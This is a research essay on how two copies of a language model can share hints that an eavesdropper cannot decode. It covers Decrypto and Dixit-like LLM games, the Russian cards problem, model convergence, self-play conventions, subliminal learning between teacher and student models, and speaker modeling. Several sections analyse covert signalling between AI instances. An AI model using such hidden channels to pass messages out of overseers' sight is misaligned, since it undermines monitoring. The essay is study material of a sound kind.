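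People find out what they share in several ways. In examples from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a host introduces two guests who both ski, a tourist asks a stranger "Are you from around here?", and a visitor notices Mozart sonatas on a colleague's piano. Two instances of a language model can learn what they share only from the text in their prompts, so the experimenter usually has to tell them.

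### Hiding a reference from an overhearer

In *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers* (1987), Clark and Schaefer studied partners who, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark describe it, tried to conceal what they were referring to from someone listening. The study also had an "indifference" group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to conceal something from what an overhearer would miss anyway.

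Clark and Schaefer called information that the partners could exploit and the overhearer lacked a "private key". It counts as exclusive context here because nobody issued it. A study guide for the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's *Psychology 405 (Spring, 2014)* also lists "communal" and "personal" keys. A communal key comes from belonging to the same group, such as skiers or residents of a town, and a personal key comes from experiences the partners shared. A communal key fails if the overhearer also belongs to the group. Two copies of a language model learned from the same texts, so in effect they belong to all the same groups, and only something like a personal key can give the teammate an advantage over the eavesdropper.

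Even speakers who know exactly what the listener can't see may give it away. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers hid one object from a listener and then described another. The listener could earn extra points by guessing the hidden object, and the experimenters told the speakers to prevent this. But speakers who hid a large square and described a smaller one were very likely to call it "the small square". The listener could see only one square, so "small" was unnecessary and suggested that the hidden object was a larger square.

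### The Russian cards problem

In the Russian cards problem, a speaker uses a teammate's private knowledge without knowing what it is. Kirkman posed the problem in 1847, according to *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem*. It appeared at a Moscow olympiad in 2000, and van Ditmarsch (2003) later named it in *The Russian Cards Problem*. There are seven cards, numbered 0 to 6. Anne (the speaker) and Bill (the teammate) get three each, and Cath (the eavesdropper) gets the last one. Anne wants to tell Bill her hand in public without letting Cath work out who holds any card but her own.

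Suppose Anne holds 0, 1 and 2, or 012 for short. She announces, truthfully, that her hand is one of these five:

012, 034, 056, 135, 246

Bill holds 345. Anne can't have any of his cards, so he crosses out 034, 056, 135 and 246, which leaves 012. He also knows that Cath has the 6.

Anne doesn't need to know Bill's hand for this to work. Given her own cards, he must have one of four hands, and each of them rules out all the false alternatives:

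| Bill's hand | Rules out 034 with | Rules out 056 with | Rules out 135 with | Rules out 246 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 3, 4 | 5 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| 346 | 3, 4 | 6 | 3 | 4, 6 |
| 356 | 3 | 5, 6 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| 456 | 4 | 5, 6 | 5 | 4, 6 |

This works because any two hands on the list share at most one card. Together they contain at least five of the seven cards and leave out at most two. Bill has three cards, so at least one of his cards is in one of the two hands, which rules that hand out.

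Cath has only the 6, so she can cross out only 056 and 246. That leaves three possibilities:

| Anne's hand | Bill's hand |
|---|---|
| 012 | 345 |
| 034 | 125 |
| 135 | 024 |

Each card from 0 to 5 is in Anne's hand in at least one row and in Bill's in at least one other, so Cath can't be certain who has any of them.

Cath does learn something from the announcement, though. Before it, Anne could have had any of 20 hands, and each card was equally likely to be hers or Bill's. If the three remaining hands are equally likely, Anne has the 0 with probability 2/3, and the same goes for the 1 and the 3. Swanson and Stinson (2012) distinguish weak security, where Cath can't place any card for certain, from perfect security, where her probabilities for each card don't change.

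*Avoiding bias in cards cryptography* (Atkinson, van Ditmarsch and Roehling, 2007) removes this bias with a list of seven hands: 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. Bill can still identify Anne's hand. Cath is left with 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each of the six cards appears in exactly two of these hands, so Anne still has a 50% probability of holding each one. Cath has a one in four chance of guessing the whole hand, which gives Bill an advantage of 75 percentage points.

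These probabilities assume that Anne's choice of list doesn't depend on which of the listed hands is hers. If she always put her real hand first, an eavesdropper who knew this habit would learn her hand. An eavesdropper running the same model as Anne might well know the habit, so Anne should shuffle the list.

Earlier, a secret the speaker didn't know was no use to the teammate, because the game drew its codes independently of it. Here the deal connects Bill's cards with Anne's. Bill starts with four possibilities for Anne's hand, while Cath starts with 20. Anne needs to know only that Bill holds three of the cards she lacks and Cath holds one.

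### What an author's name is worth

An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues shows a similar effect in language models. In Historical Allegories, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 270 stories that alluded to 27 historical events without naming them. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, then interpreted the stories, sometimes with an author's name in the prompt. The experimenters chose names to suit the events, such as a typical Indian name for an event in Indian history. The instructions for writing the stories didn't mention these names, so Gemini couldn't tailor the stories to them.

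This is a clean comparison between copies of one model, because both read the same story and only one has the name. Told to act as a "deep reader", GPT-5 identified the event 45% of the time without the name and 57% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to act as a historian, improved from 63% to 72%. The name helped at least slightly in all 18 combinations of model and instructions, though not every improvement was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 0.3 percentage points as a deep reader, so a clue that helps one model may barely help another.

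The instructions had a larger effect than the author's name. Without the name, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 26% right as a literary critic and 63% as a historian. But the historian's instructions were the same for every story, so an eavesdropper could close that part of the gap by looking for historical parallels without being told to. It couldn't work out the author's name that way.

### Shared stories in Visual Allusions

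In Visual Allusions, the Dixit-like game, a speaker has to use the exclusive context deliberately. Without shared stories, models mostly give clues that are too easy. Ahuja and colleagues ran a 100-game tournament among seven models, and the share of clues that every listener solved ranged from 52% for Gemma 3 27B to 76% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 once chose a card with a many-headed dragon and gave the clue "Too many heads of department".

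In the next experiment, two copies of a model received the same ten stories and played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had no stories. The prompt told each partner who else knew the stories and suggested giving clues that only that player would understand. The models therefore didn't have to discover this advantage themselves, and the stories were almost a secret key, though the speaker still had to find a suitable clue.

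The stronger models managed this some of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50% in relative terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, chose a card with a turkey on it and referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner could recognise.

Even so, these models scored only about half the possible points as storytellers. Often a clue referred to a story but also described the card well enough for everyone to find it. For instance, "the turkey that ruined Thanksgiving" would allude to a story, but anyone could find the card by looking for a turkey. The speakers who said "the small square" made a similar mistake, giving the secret away even though they too had all the information they needed.

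The drop in obvious clues doesn't by itself show that speakers were favouring their partners. Because of the chance floor, harder clues can produce more selective successes even when the listeners are identical. The spark coefficient is a better test, since it compares the partner's success with the other listeners'. But Ahuja and colleagues calculated it only for games with shared stories. The partner was a copy of the speaker and the outsiders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the partner might have done better even without the stories.

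### An advantage without awareness

Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models could infer that they shared the stories. This time the partners were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, playing against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they could remember the previous three rounds. In some games, the prompt said that the partners shared the stories. In others, each partner's prompt said only that the model was a fan of the stories and that other players might not know them.

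The researchers counted how many clues referred to a story. They also checked each model's written reasoning for signs that it knew its partner had the same stories, which they called awareness.

| Speaker | Told that the partner has the stories? | Clues that use a story | Awareness | Storytelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
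| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never showed awareness unless the prompt described its partner, but it kept using the stories and its score didn't fall. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories influenced its clues simply because they were in its prompt. GPT-5 had the same stories, so it could understand the references anyway.

The condition for an informational advantage, *I*(*C*;*K* | *U*,*Z*) > 0, depends on the hint and on what each listener has, not on what the speaker believes about them. If a speaker's hints happen to depend on material that only the teammate shares, the teammate gains an advantage even if the speaker has never considered what anyone else knows.

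GPT-5's low score is just as hard to interpret. Its prompt included a warning that others might not know the stories. A speaker who took this seriously would expect a reference to a story to baffle everyone and score nothing. Avoiding the stories may have been the more thoughtful choice, at least at first, even though it scored much worse.

As the game went on, GPT-5 had increasing evidence that its partner shared the stories in its prompt, because the partner kept referring to them. Suppose GPT-5 initially put the probability of this at 5%, and that half the clues from a partner who shared the stories would contain a recognisable reference, compared with one in 100 from a partner who didn't. One clue with such a reference would raise the probability to about 72%, and a second to above 99%. Ahuja and colleagues found little sign that either model made this inference.

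Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of awareness. OpenAI provides only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning, and even a complete record may leave out things that influenced the answer. The high figures in games where the models were told about their partner show that the measure can detect awareness, but those models only had to repeat information from the prompt. The measure may have missed some awareness in the other games.

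### Is one third a low score in Attuned?

In Attuned, the Wavelength-like game with a scale from 0 to 100, six models played 105 games, seven for each pairing. Ahuja and colleagues report that MindRead, the share of hints that succeed selectively, ranged from 29% to 37% and averaged 33%. They consider this low and suggest that the models may have a limited theory of mind.

Whether 33% is low depends on what identical listeners would score. If the teammate and the opponent were equally good at interpreting the hint, each would be closer to the target equally often. If a share *t* of rounds were tied and ties counted as failures, the teammate would succeed in (1 − *t*)/2 of all rounds, which is 50% with no ties and 33% if a third of rounds are tied. Ties could be common, since the guesses are whole numbers and models may prefer round ones such as 70 or 75. The scoring rules don't cover ties.

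Ahuja and colleagues also define MindRead in two ways. In their main text, the teammate only has to be closer than the opponents. In their appendix, the speaker's team must score two, three or four points, so the teammate's guess must also be within 12.5 points of the target. Let *q* be the probability that a single guess is that close. If there are no ties and the two guesses are independent, identical listeners would have a MindRead score of

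$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one guess is close enough, and the teammate's guess is the better one half the time. If *q* is 42%, the result is 33%, which matches the models' average score. Listeners who guessed at random would score about 21%, and listeners who always came close would score 50%.

The opposing teams were different models, so some listeners were probably better guessers than others. This difference should largely cancel out in the overall average, because a good guesser raises its own team's score when its partner speaks and lowers the other team's score when that team speaks. The average of 33% is consistent with no selective communication, though it could also include a real advantage if most guesses were far from the target. The share of rounds in which the opponents were closer would help tell these possibilities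 apart.

Winning games isn't good evidence of selective hinting either. GPT-5-mini won 66% of its games, more than any other model, but its MindRead score of 34% was close to average. Its wins may have come partly from interpreting its opponents' hints well.

A scale also protects a secret less well than a code does. Suppose the target is 55 on a scale from comedy to tragedy, and the speaker refers to the ending of a story that only the teammate has read. An opponent who doesn't understand the reference might guess 50 and be only five points off. Across all possible targets, a guess of 50 is within 12.5 points a quarter of the time.

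### Knowledge cut-off dates

Models can also have exclusive context in their weights. A model's training data end at some date, its knowledge cut-off, and the model has no information about later events unless someone adds them to its prompt. Lupu and colleagues' hint for "plane", the name of a politician recently in the news, could therefore work against an eavesdropper with an earlier cut-off.

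Choosing a recent story gains the speaker nothing if the eavesdropper is the newest of the three models, because its training data probably covers all the news that the others' data does. With an older eavesdropper, the speaker still has to judge which events came after the eavesdropper's cut-off, which is difficult if the eavesdropper's model is unknown.

This source of advantage disappears between copies of one model, because they have the same weights and therefore the same training cut-off. The eavesdropper learned the same facts about the politician in training as the speaker did, and none of the copies learned about a story that broke after the cut-off.

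An experimenter can restore the teammate's advantage through prompts or tools. A recent news article placed in the speaker's and teammate's prompts would serve the same purpose as the stories in Visual Allusions. Giving only these two players a web search tool would also work if both found the article. If the eavesdropper can search too, it can look up the politician's name, and any remaining gap would come from how well each listener searches.

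The added material also has to be something the eavesdropper can't recall from training. Giving two copies of a model the text of *Hamlet* would tell them little that a third copy doesn't already know. If the experimenter picked *Hamlet* at random from 1,000 famous works, knowing the choice would still give the players an advantage of about 10 bits, but one recognisable reference to Ophelia could reveal it. The advantage lasts longer with obscure stories, because an eavesdropper who recognises that a hint refers to a story still can't read the story. However, the stories in Visual Allusions come from a published dataset, so a future model may know them from training.

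## Conventions specific to one model

A convention is a regular way of linking hints to meanings, such as using "Zeus" as a hint for "thunder". Conventions stored in a model's weights are the same in every copy, so they belong to *Z*, the material that both listeners hold, and can't by themselves give the teammate an advantage over the eavesdropper.

A shared convention can still make a key more useful, because it gives the speaker more hints that the teammate will decode. With more hints to choose from for each keyword, the speaker can avoid those that resemble earlier ones. "Oil" would be a risky hint for "fire" if the teammate's associations differed from the speaker's. If they share the same associations, "oil" may be as clear as "flame", and it gives an eavesdropper without the keywords less to match against earlier hints.

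### Decrypto's word-embedding players

The rule-based players that Lupu and colleagues built for Decrypto show this effect in a pure form, because all they know about a word is its embedding. The researchers used two published sets of embeddings. GloVe comes from web pages and covers 2.2 million words, and Word2Vec comes from Google News articles. The players compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

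$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the words are barely related.

The speaker, as before, draws each hint from the *K* nouns nearest the keyword (*K* is again a number), and the teammate picks the nearest keyword. The speaker has a stock of 5,696 common nouns and never repeats a hint. The eavesdropper has only the averages of the past hints under each digit, *m*₁ to *m*₄. For new hints *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, it guesses the code *c* that maximises

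$$s(h_1, m_{c_1}) + s(h_2, m_{c_2}) + s(h_3, m_{c_3})$$

A teammate with the speaker's embedding can't make a mistake, because the speaker has already thrown out every hint that lies closer to the wrong keyword and the teammate repeats the same comparison. This holds for any *K*, so Lupu and colleagues could make matched pairs as strong as they liked by raising *K*.

Players with different embeddings have no such guarantee. GloVe and Word2Vec players still understand each other well when *K* is small, but above *K* = 128 most of their games end in miscommunication. The eavesdropper in these games was Llama 3.1-70B, but the same trends appeared with every other eavesdropper, including the embedding players. A matched pair can therefore succeed even when the eavesdropper shares its embedding.

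### What "oil" tells an eavesdropper

Lupu and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with the keyword "fire". In GloVe, the 50th most similar noun is "oil", so a GloVe speaker with *K* = 50 might offer it, and a GloVe teammate would match it to "fire" because that is the closest of the four keywords. In Word2Vec, "oil" isn't among the 1,000 nouns most similar to "fire", so a Word2Vec teammate could easily assign it to another keyword.

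An eavesdropper that also has GloVe can look up everything near "oil", which includes "fire" but presumably also words related to engines, paint and cooking. It hasn't been told that "fire" is a keyword or which digit the word belongs to.

A rough calculation shows how much protection a larger *K* gives. Imagine an eavesdropper cleverer than the published one, who knows the embedding, the value of *K* and the pool of 680 possible keywords. For each digit, it keeps only the keywords that have every past hint among their *K* nearest nouns. If these neighbourhoods were spread evenly over the 5,696 nouns, the number of wrong keywords left after *n* hints would be about

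$$679 \times \left(\frac{K}{5696}\right)^n$$

| *K* | Wrong keywords left after 1 hint | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9 | less than 0.01 | – | – |
| 128 | 15 | 0.3 | less than 0.01 | – |
| 1,000 | 119 | 21 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The shared embedding therefore delays this eavesdropper but doesn't stop it. A full game has about six hints for each keyword, enough to overcome the delay even at *K* = 1,000. Similar keywords, such as "fire" and "flame", would share many neighbours, so some wrong candidates would take longer to rule out than the formula suggests. Part of the matched pairs' strength at high *K* must come from playing against an eavesdropper that only takes averages.

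### Language models show no such gap

If language models had private associations like these, a speaker and teammate from the same model should miscommunicate less often than a pair from different models. Lupu and colleagues looked for this difference and didn't find it. The miscommunication rate depended most on which model played the teammate, and Llama 3.1-8B did worst. The method could detect a mismatch, since pairs of one language model and one embedding player miscommunicated far more often than pairs of two language models or two embedding players.

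However, the comparison may cover few models. The caption mentions six agents, but in discussing this result Lupu and colleagues name only two language models, Llama 3.1-8B and Llama 3.1-70B. Both are from the same company and generation, so their associations are probably unusually alike.

Better evidence comes from Codenames, another word-association game. The speaker sees which of 25 words on the table belong to the team, and gives a one-word clue and the number of words it refers to. The teammate picks words, and loses the game by picking the "assassin". Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval, in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, had each pair play 100 games without opponents. The score is the number of turns needed, or 25 for a loss, so lower is better. Averaging their results for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 gives the last two rows:

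| Speaker and teammate | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec with Word2Vec | 6.8 | 0% |
| GloVe with GloVe | 5.2 | 0% |
| One of each | 12.3 | 23% |
| A language model with itself | 10.5 | 15% |
| Two different language models | 10.9 | 17% |

Changing partners doubles the embedding players' scores but changes the language models' scores by only 0.4 points, which is small enough to be chance. The four language models come from four different companies, so a common developer is a less likely explanation for their agreement. However, all four are from 2024, and the test didn't include an eavesdropper.

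### Similar associations, or obvious hints?

One explanation is that different language models have learned much the same associations. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were using embeddings of whole texts. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The paper suggests that this similarity may come from shared training data or from training on other models' output.

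*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Among such pairs, 20% to 32% passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. The original answers passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained.

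Their own experiment is closer to a hinting game. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. If "time" were a Decrypto keyword, any of these models could easily decode the hint "river", whichever one gave it. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other keywords would probably produce less agreement.

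Similarly, *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompts designed to increase models' creativity made individual ideas more unusual, but models from different providers still converged on similar ideas.

Copies of one model agree more often than different models do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name, for example, a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the instructions rewarded matching another player's answer, two copies agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When the instructions rewarded giving different answers, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies in both conditions. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, also found that models from one family matched each other's choices substantially better than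 mixed groups did.

A speaker that tries to escape a copy of itself by being obscure may fail. The models often recognised in their written reasoning that they should pick something unusual, but two copies still picked the same thing 27% of the time.

These results fit with the lack of a gap in Decrypto because decoding a hint is easier than matching an answer. In the naming game, both players must produce the same answer from a huge number of options, while a Decrypto teammate only has to see that "river" suits "time" better than it suits three other keywords. Two models that would give quite different hints can therefore still decode each other's.

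A second explanation is that the speakers' hints are too obvious for private associations to matter. Lupu and colleagues' instructions to the speaker include a worked example with "cap" for "hat", "flame" for "fire" and "solve" for "answer". Almost any listener with the keywords could decode these. The embedding players also decoded each other's hints easily at *K* = 16, and their differences emerged only when the hints became more remote. Language models that choose obvious hints might differ from each other just as much without the results showing it.

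The Codenames results partly test this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most ambitious clues of the four models, covering an average of two words each, compared with 1.3 for Llama. If ambitious clues relied on private associations, Claude's best partner should have been its own copy. But Claude lost 22% of games with its copy and an average of 23% with the other three models. This favours the first explanation, although a clue for two words can still rest on common knowledge.

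A direct test would ask each speaker for hints ranging from obvious to remote, then give those hints and the keywords to a copy of the speaker and to other models. If the copy's lead grew as the hints became more remote, the models would differ in ways that obvious hints don't reveal. If the copy never led, the models' associations would be similar even far from the keyword. Any lead would be an advantage over other models, and an eavesdropper from the same model would share it.

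### Conventions from training together

Models that train together can acquire conventions that outsiders don't understand. In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing all the roles itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game to show the problem this causes. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers give 1 point if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9 if both choose it. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, since its partner is itself and makes the same choice. Two agents that trained separately will probably settle on different levers and score nothing. If two strangers choose among the nine at random, they score 0.11 points on average, so they should both choose the tenth lever.

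Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected score *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[J(\pi_1, \varphi(\pi_2))\big]$$

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. A strategy that depends on an arbitrary label now fails in training, because the partner's labels keep changing.

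They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and learn about them from their partner's hints about colour or number. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random seed and the network design.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
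| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

(The extra task was to predict whether a card was ready to play or safe to discard.)

The self-play agents understood their training partners almost perfectly but could hardly understand other agents. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second". The five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, so picking one of these arbitrarily during training is like picking a key of up to 6.9 bits.

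Hanabi has no eavesdropper, but if one were added, an agent from another training run would not understand these hints. A copy of the speaker's own agent would have the same colour code in its weights, so it could understand the hints as well as the teammate if it could see the same cards.

Other-play doesn't remove every private convention. One of the agents it produced used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the colours are swapped. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for choosing between strategies that are equally good under other-play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that partners may still have several equally good options after training has removed the arbitrary conventions, and uses shared attention to help them settle on one.

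Arbitrary conventions are less necessary for language models because words already have meanings. Nothing in Hanabi favours red over blue, but nearly any model that has learned English will associate "Zeus" more closely with "thunder" than with "plane". Enough self-play on Decrypto could change this, and Lupu and colleagues suggest studying whether it would give language models the same idiosyncratic habits.

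### Signals that depend on a common base model

Subliminal learning is a striking case of a signal that works best between copies of a model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). A "teacher" model instructed to love owls continues sequences of random-looking numbers. The experimenters discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then train a "student" on the remaining sequences. The student is a fresh copy of the same base model without the instruction. After training, it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

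Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if teacher and student share a base model. Later results are less absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose history they knew exactly, including several versions of Pythia-160M. They counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did.

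| What teacher and student share | Clear successes | Median rise in probability among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the same architecture (Pythia and another model, OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

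A common base isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. This direction affects both the model's opinion of owls and its choice of numbers, but its effect on the numbers depends largely on the model. When Blank and colleagues applied such shifts to two models, each got better at predicting number sequences it had produced under the matching instruction. The shift made one of them, OLMo, worse at predicting sequences produced by another model, Qwen.

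In a hinting game, a signal like this would work well against an eavesdropper running a different model but fail against a copy of the speaker's model. If the speaker published the numbers, an eavesdropper with the same base model could train on them and acquire the same preference as the teammate. The comparison with hints is also loose, because the student learns by changing its weights over thousands of examples, while a Decrypto teammate reads three hints with its weights fixed.

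One further finding shows how two instances with identical weights could differ in whether they follow a learned convention. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with an opening line in every prompt that called the model ChatGPT. With that line in place, one version of the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions about its preferences. With Qwen's usual opening line, the same student did so in 0.9%, below the 8.9% of the untrained model. (The paper's title refers to LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect without it.)

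A convention that depends on the prompt in this way could give the teammate an advantage over an eavesdropper running the same model. If only the teammate's prompt contained the line that activates the convention, that short line would be a private input. It would need to be hard to guess, since an eavesdropper could try "You are ChatGPT" in its own prompt.

### Keeping a convention from the eavesdropper

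An experimenter can also make a convention exclusive by training the speaker and teammate on it but not the eavesdropper. Suppose the partners learn a random codebook that assigns a different nonsense phrase to each of Decrypto's 24 codes, and the experimenter suspends the rule that hints must refer to the keywords. There are 24 × 23 × … × 1 possible codebooks, so theirs contains 79 bits of information, more than twice as much as the keywords.

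The codebook works perfectly for one game, because codes don't repeat within a game and the eavesdropper can only guess among those it hasn't yet heard. But the weights, and so the codebook, stay the same for the next game. An eavesdropper that kept the record of eight turns would recognise the first phrase of a second game a third of the time. Including lucky guesses, it would intercept that turn with probability 9/24 (37.5%), up from 4.2% in the first game. Kerckhoffs's advice to keep secrets where they are easy to replace applies here, because changing the codebook means training both partners again, while changing the keywords only requires a new prompt.

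This experiment would no longer be same-model play, even if all three players had started as the same model and kept the same name, because the eavesdropper's weights would differ from the partners'. Giving the eavesdropper a copy of the partners' weights would give it their whole codebook.

Private memory makes a convention exclusive without changing any weights. A glossary in the speaker's and teammate's prompts, or a record of practice rounds in which they settled on "oil" for "fire", works as a key, like any other private history.

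## What it takes to model two listeners who are copies of oneself

A speaker can't know more than a copy of itself, but it should be unusually good at predicting one. If both listeners have the speaker's weights, the speaker can predict their guesses from what it would guess in their place. A formal model of the speaker and both listeners is useful for seeing how much this could help.

### The Rational Speech Act framework

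Linguists and psychologists often describe hinting with the Rational Speech Act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every meaning that doesn't fit the words. The speaker chooses words that this listener would understand. A real listener then infers which meaning would have led such a speaker to choose those words.

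Lupu and colleagues add an eavesdropper. Their literal listener has the keywords and treats all unused codes that fit the hints as equally likely. The utility *U*(*h*, *m*) of hints *h* for code *m* is the same weighted sum as before, β log *P*_lit + ε log(1 − *P*_Eve).

The speaker chooses hints with probability

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(h \mid m) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(h,m)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\lambda U(h',m)}}$$

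The number λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. At zero it picks at random, and when λ is very large it always picks the hints with the highest utility. The teammate then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{teammate}}(m \mid h) \propto P(m)\, P_{\text{speaker}}(h \mid m)$$

The speaker's choice depends on *P*_Eve, so the teammate's inference does too. An ideal teammate considers how the speaker expected the eavesdropper to interpret the hints.

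(The published derivation has a sign error. Lupu and colleagues subtract a cost from the utility and define the cost as ε log(1 − *P*_Eve). That quantity is never positive, so subtracting it would reward interceptions. The cost should be −ε log(1 − *P*_Eve), which gives the utility above.)

Suppose the keywords are again star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the record has "bass" under 2, "Zeus" under 3 and "takeoff" under 4. On the second turn, the speaker's first and third hints are "lightning" and "runway", so both listeners know that the code is 3-1-4 or 3-2-4. The middle hint must point to star or jazz.

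"Fusion" fits both, because nuclear fusion powers stars and jazz fusion is a style of music. The speaker could also give a clear hint, "galaxy" for star or "Honda" for jazz (Honda sells a car called the Jazz). Suppose the eavesdropper puts a hint that resembles "bass" under 2 in 80% of cases, and puts any other hint under 1 in 70% of cases. With β, ε and λ all set to 1:

| Keyword meant | Middle hint | Literal listener decodes | Eavesdropper decodes | Utility | Speaker picks it |
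|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| star | fusion | 50% | 20% | −0.92 | 57% |
| star | galaxy | 100% | 70% | −1.20 | 43% |
| jazz | fusion | 50% | 80% | −2.30 | 12.5% |
| jazz | Honda | 100% | 30% | −0.36 | 87.5% |

A speaker who means star leans towards "fusion", because the eavesdropper will probably match it with "bass". A speaker who means jazz avoids it for the same reason. A teammate who hears "fusion" should therefore put the probability of star at 0.57/(0.57 + 0.125), or 82%. If the teammate ignored the eavesdropper, by setting ε to zero, it would put the probability at 50%. If it knew that the speaker was more careful, with λ at 3, it would put the probability at over 99%.

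Lupu and colleagues write out the teammate's inference in full but drop the sum in the denominator of the speaker's rule. That sum covers every hint the speaker could have given, and it has to stay because it differs for each code. Dropping it hardly matters here, giving 80% instead of 82%. But if the only alternative for jazz were "trumpet", which the eavesdropper would put under 2 in 80% of cases, a speaker who meant jazz would have no safe hint and would say "fusion" a third of the time. The correct probability of star would then fall to 63%, while the shortened formula would still give 80%.

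Modeling the speaker's view of the eavesdropper helps the teammate only when a hint is ambiguous to someone who has the keywords. The hint "galaxy" fits only one keyword, so any teammate with the list can decode it without thinking about anybody else. The paper's claim that the teammate must do this modeling whenever an interception would matter is therefore too strong.

The framework takes *P*_Eve as given, but an eavesdropper could also reason about the speaker. It could infer that a careful speaker who meant 2 would avoid musical words, so "fusion" probably belongs under 1. The speaker's estimate of 20% would then be wrong, and the speaker would have to revise it. Psychologists count such steps of reasoning in level-*k* models. According to *EnactToM* (2026), which tests how well AI agents act on what others believe, experiments with these models show that people take a limited number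 of steps, which varies from person to person. A speaker facing its own copy has some reason to expect the copy to stop at the same step as it would.

### When the teammate doesn't know the speaker

The teammate may not know how its speaker chooses hints. An extension of the framework handles this by averaging over possible speakers *s*:

$$P_{\text{teammate}}(m \mid h) \propto P(m) \sum_s P(s)\, P_s(h \mid m)$$

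When the speaker and teammate are the same model, a teammate that knows who the speaker is needs only one term of this sum, its own way of choosing hints. With a human speaker, it needs other terms. Lupu and colleagues replayed their ten recorded games between human pairs and gave the speakers' hints to models in place of the human teammates. The human teammates had miscommunicated 11 times in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 12.7 miscommunications, GPT-4o 17.3 and Llama 3.1-70B 18.7, out of a possible 20.

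Some of this gap probably comes from the models being weak at the game. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was the strongest model in games among language models, and with human hints it did slightly worse than GPT-4o and Llama, at 19.7. Skill at reading other models' hints evidently doesn't carry over fully to reading people's.

### What a wrong model of the eavesdropper costs

Lupu and colleagues also ask what happens if the speaker's estimate of the eavesdropper is wrong. To simplify, they assume the teammate decodes every hint under consideration, so only interception matters, and they set ε to 1.

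Let *Q*(*h*) be the probability that the speaker picks hint *h* given its own, possibly mistaken, estimate. Let *T*(*h*) be the probability that it would pick *h* if it knew the true *P*_Eve:

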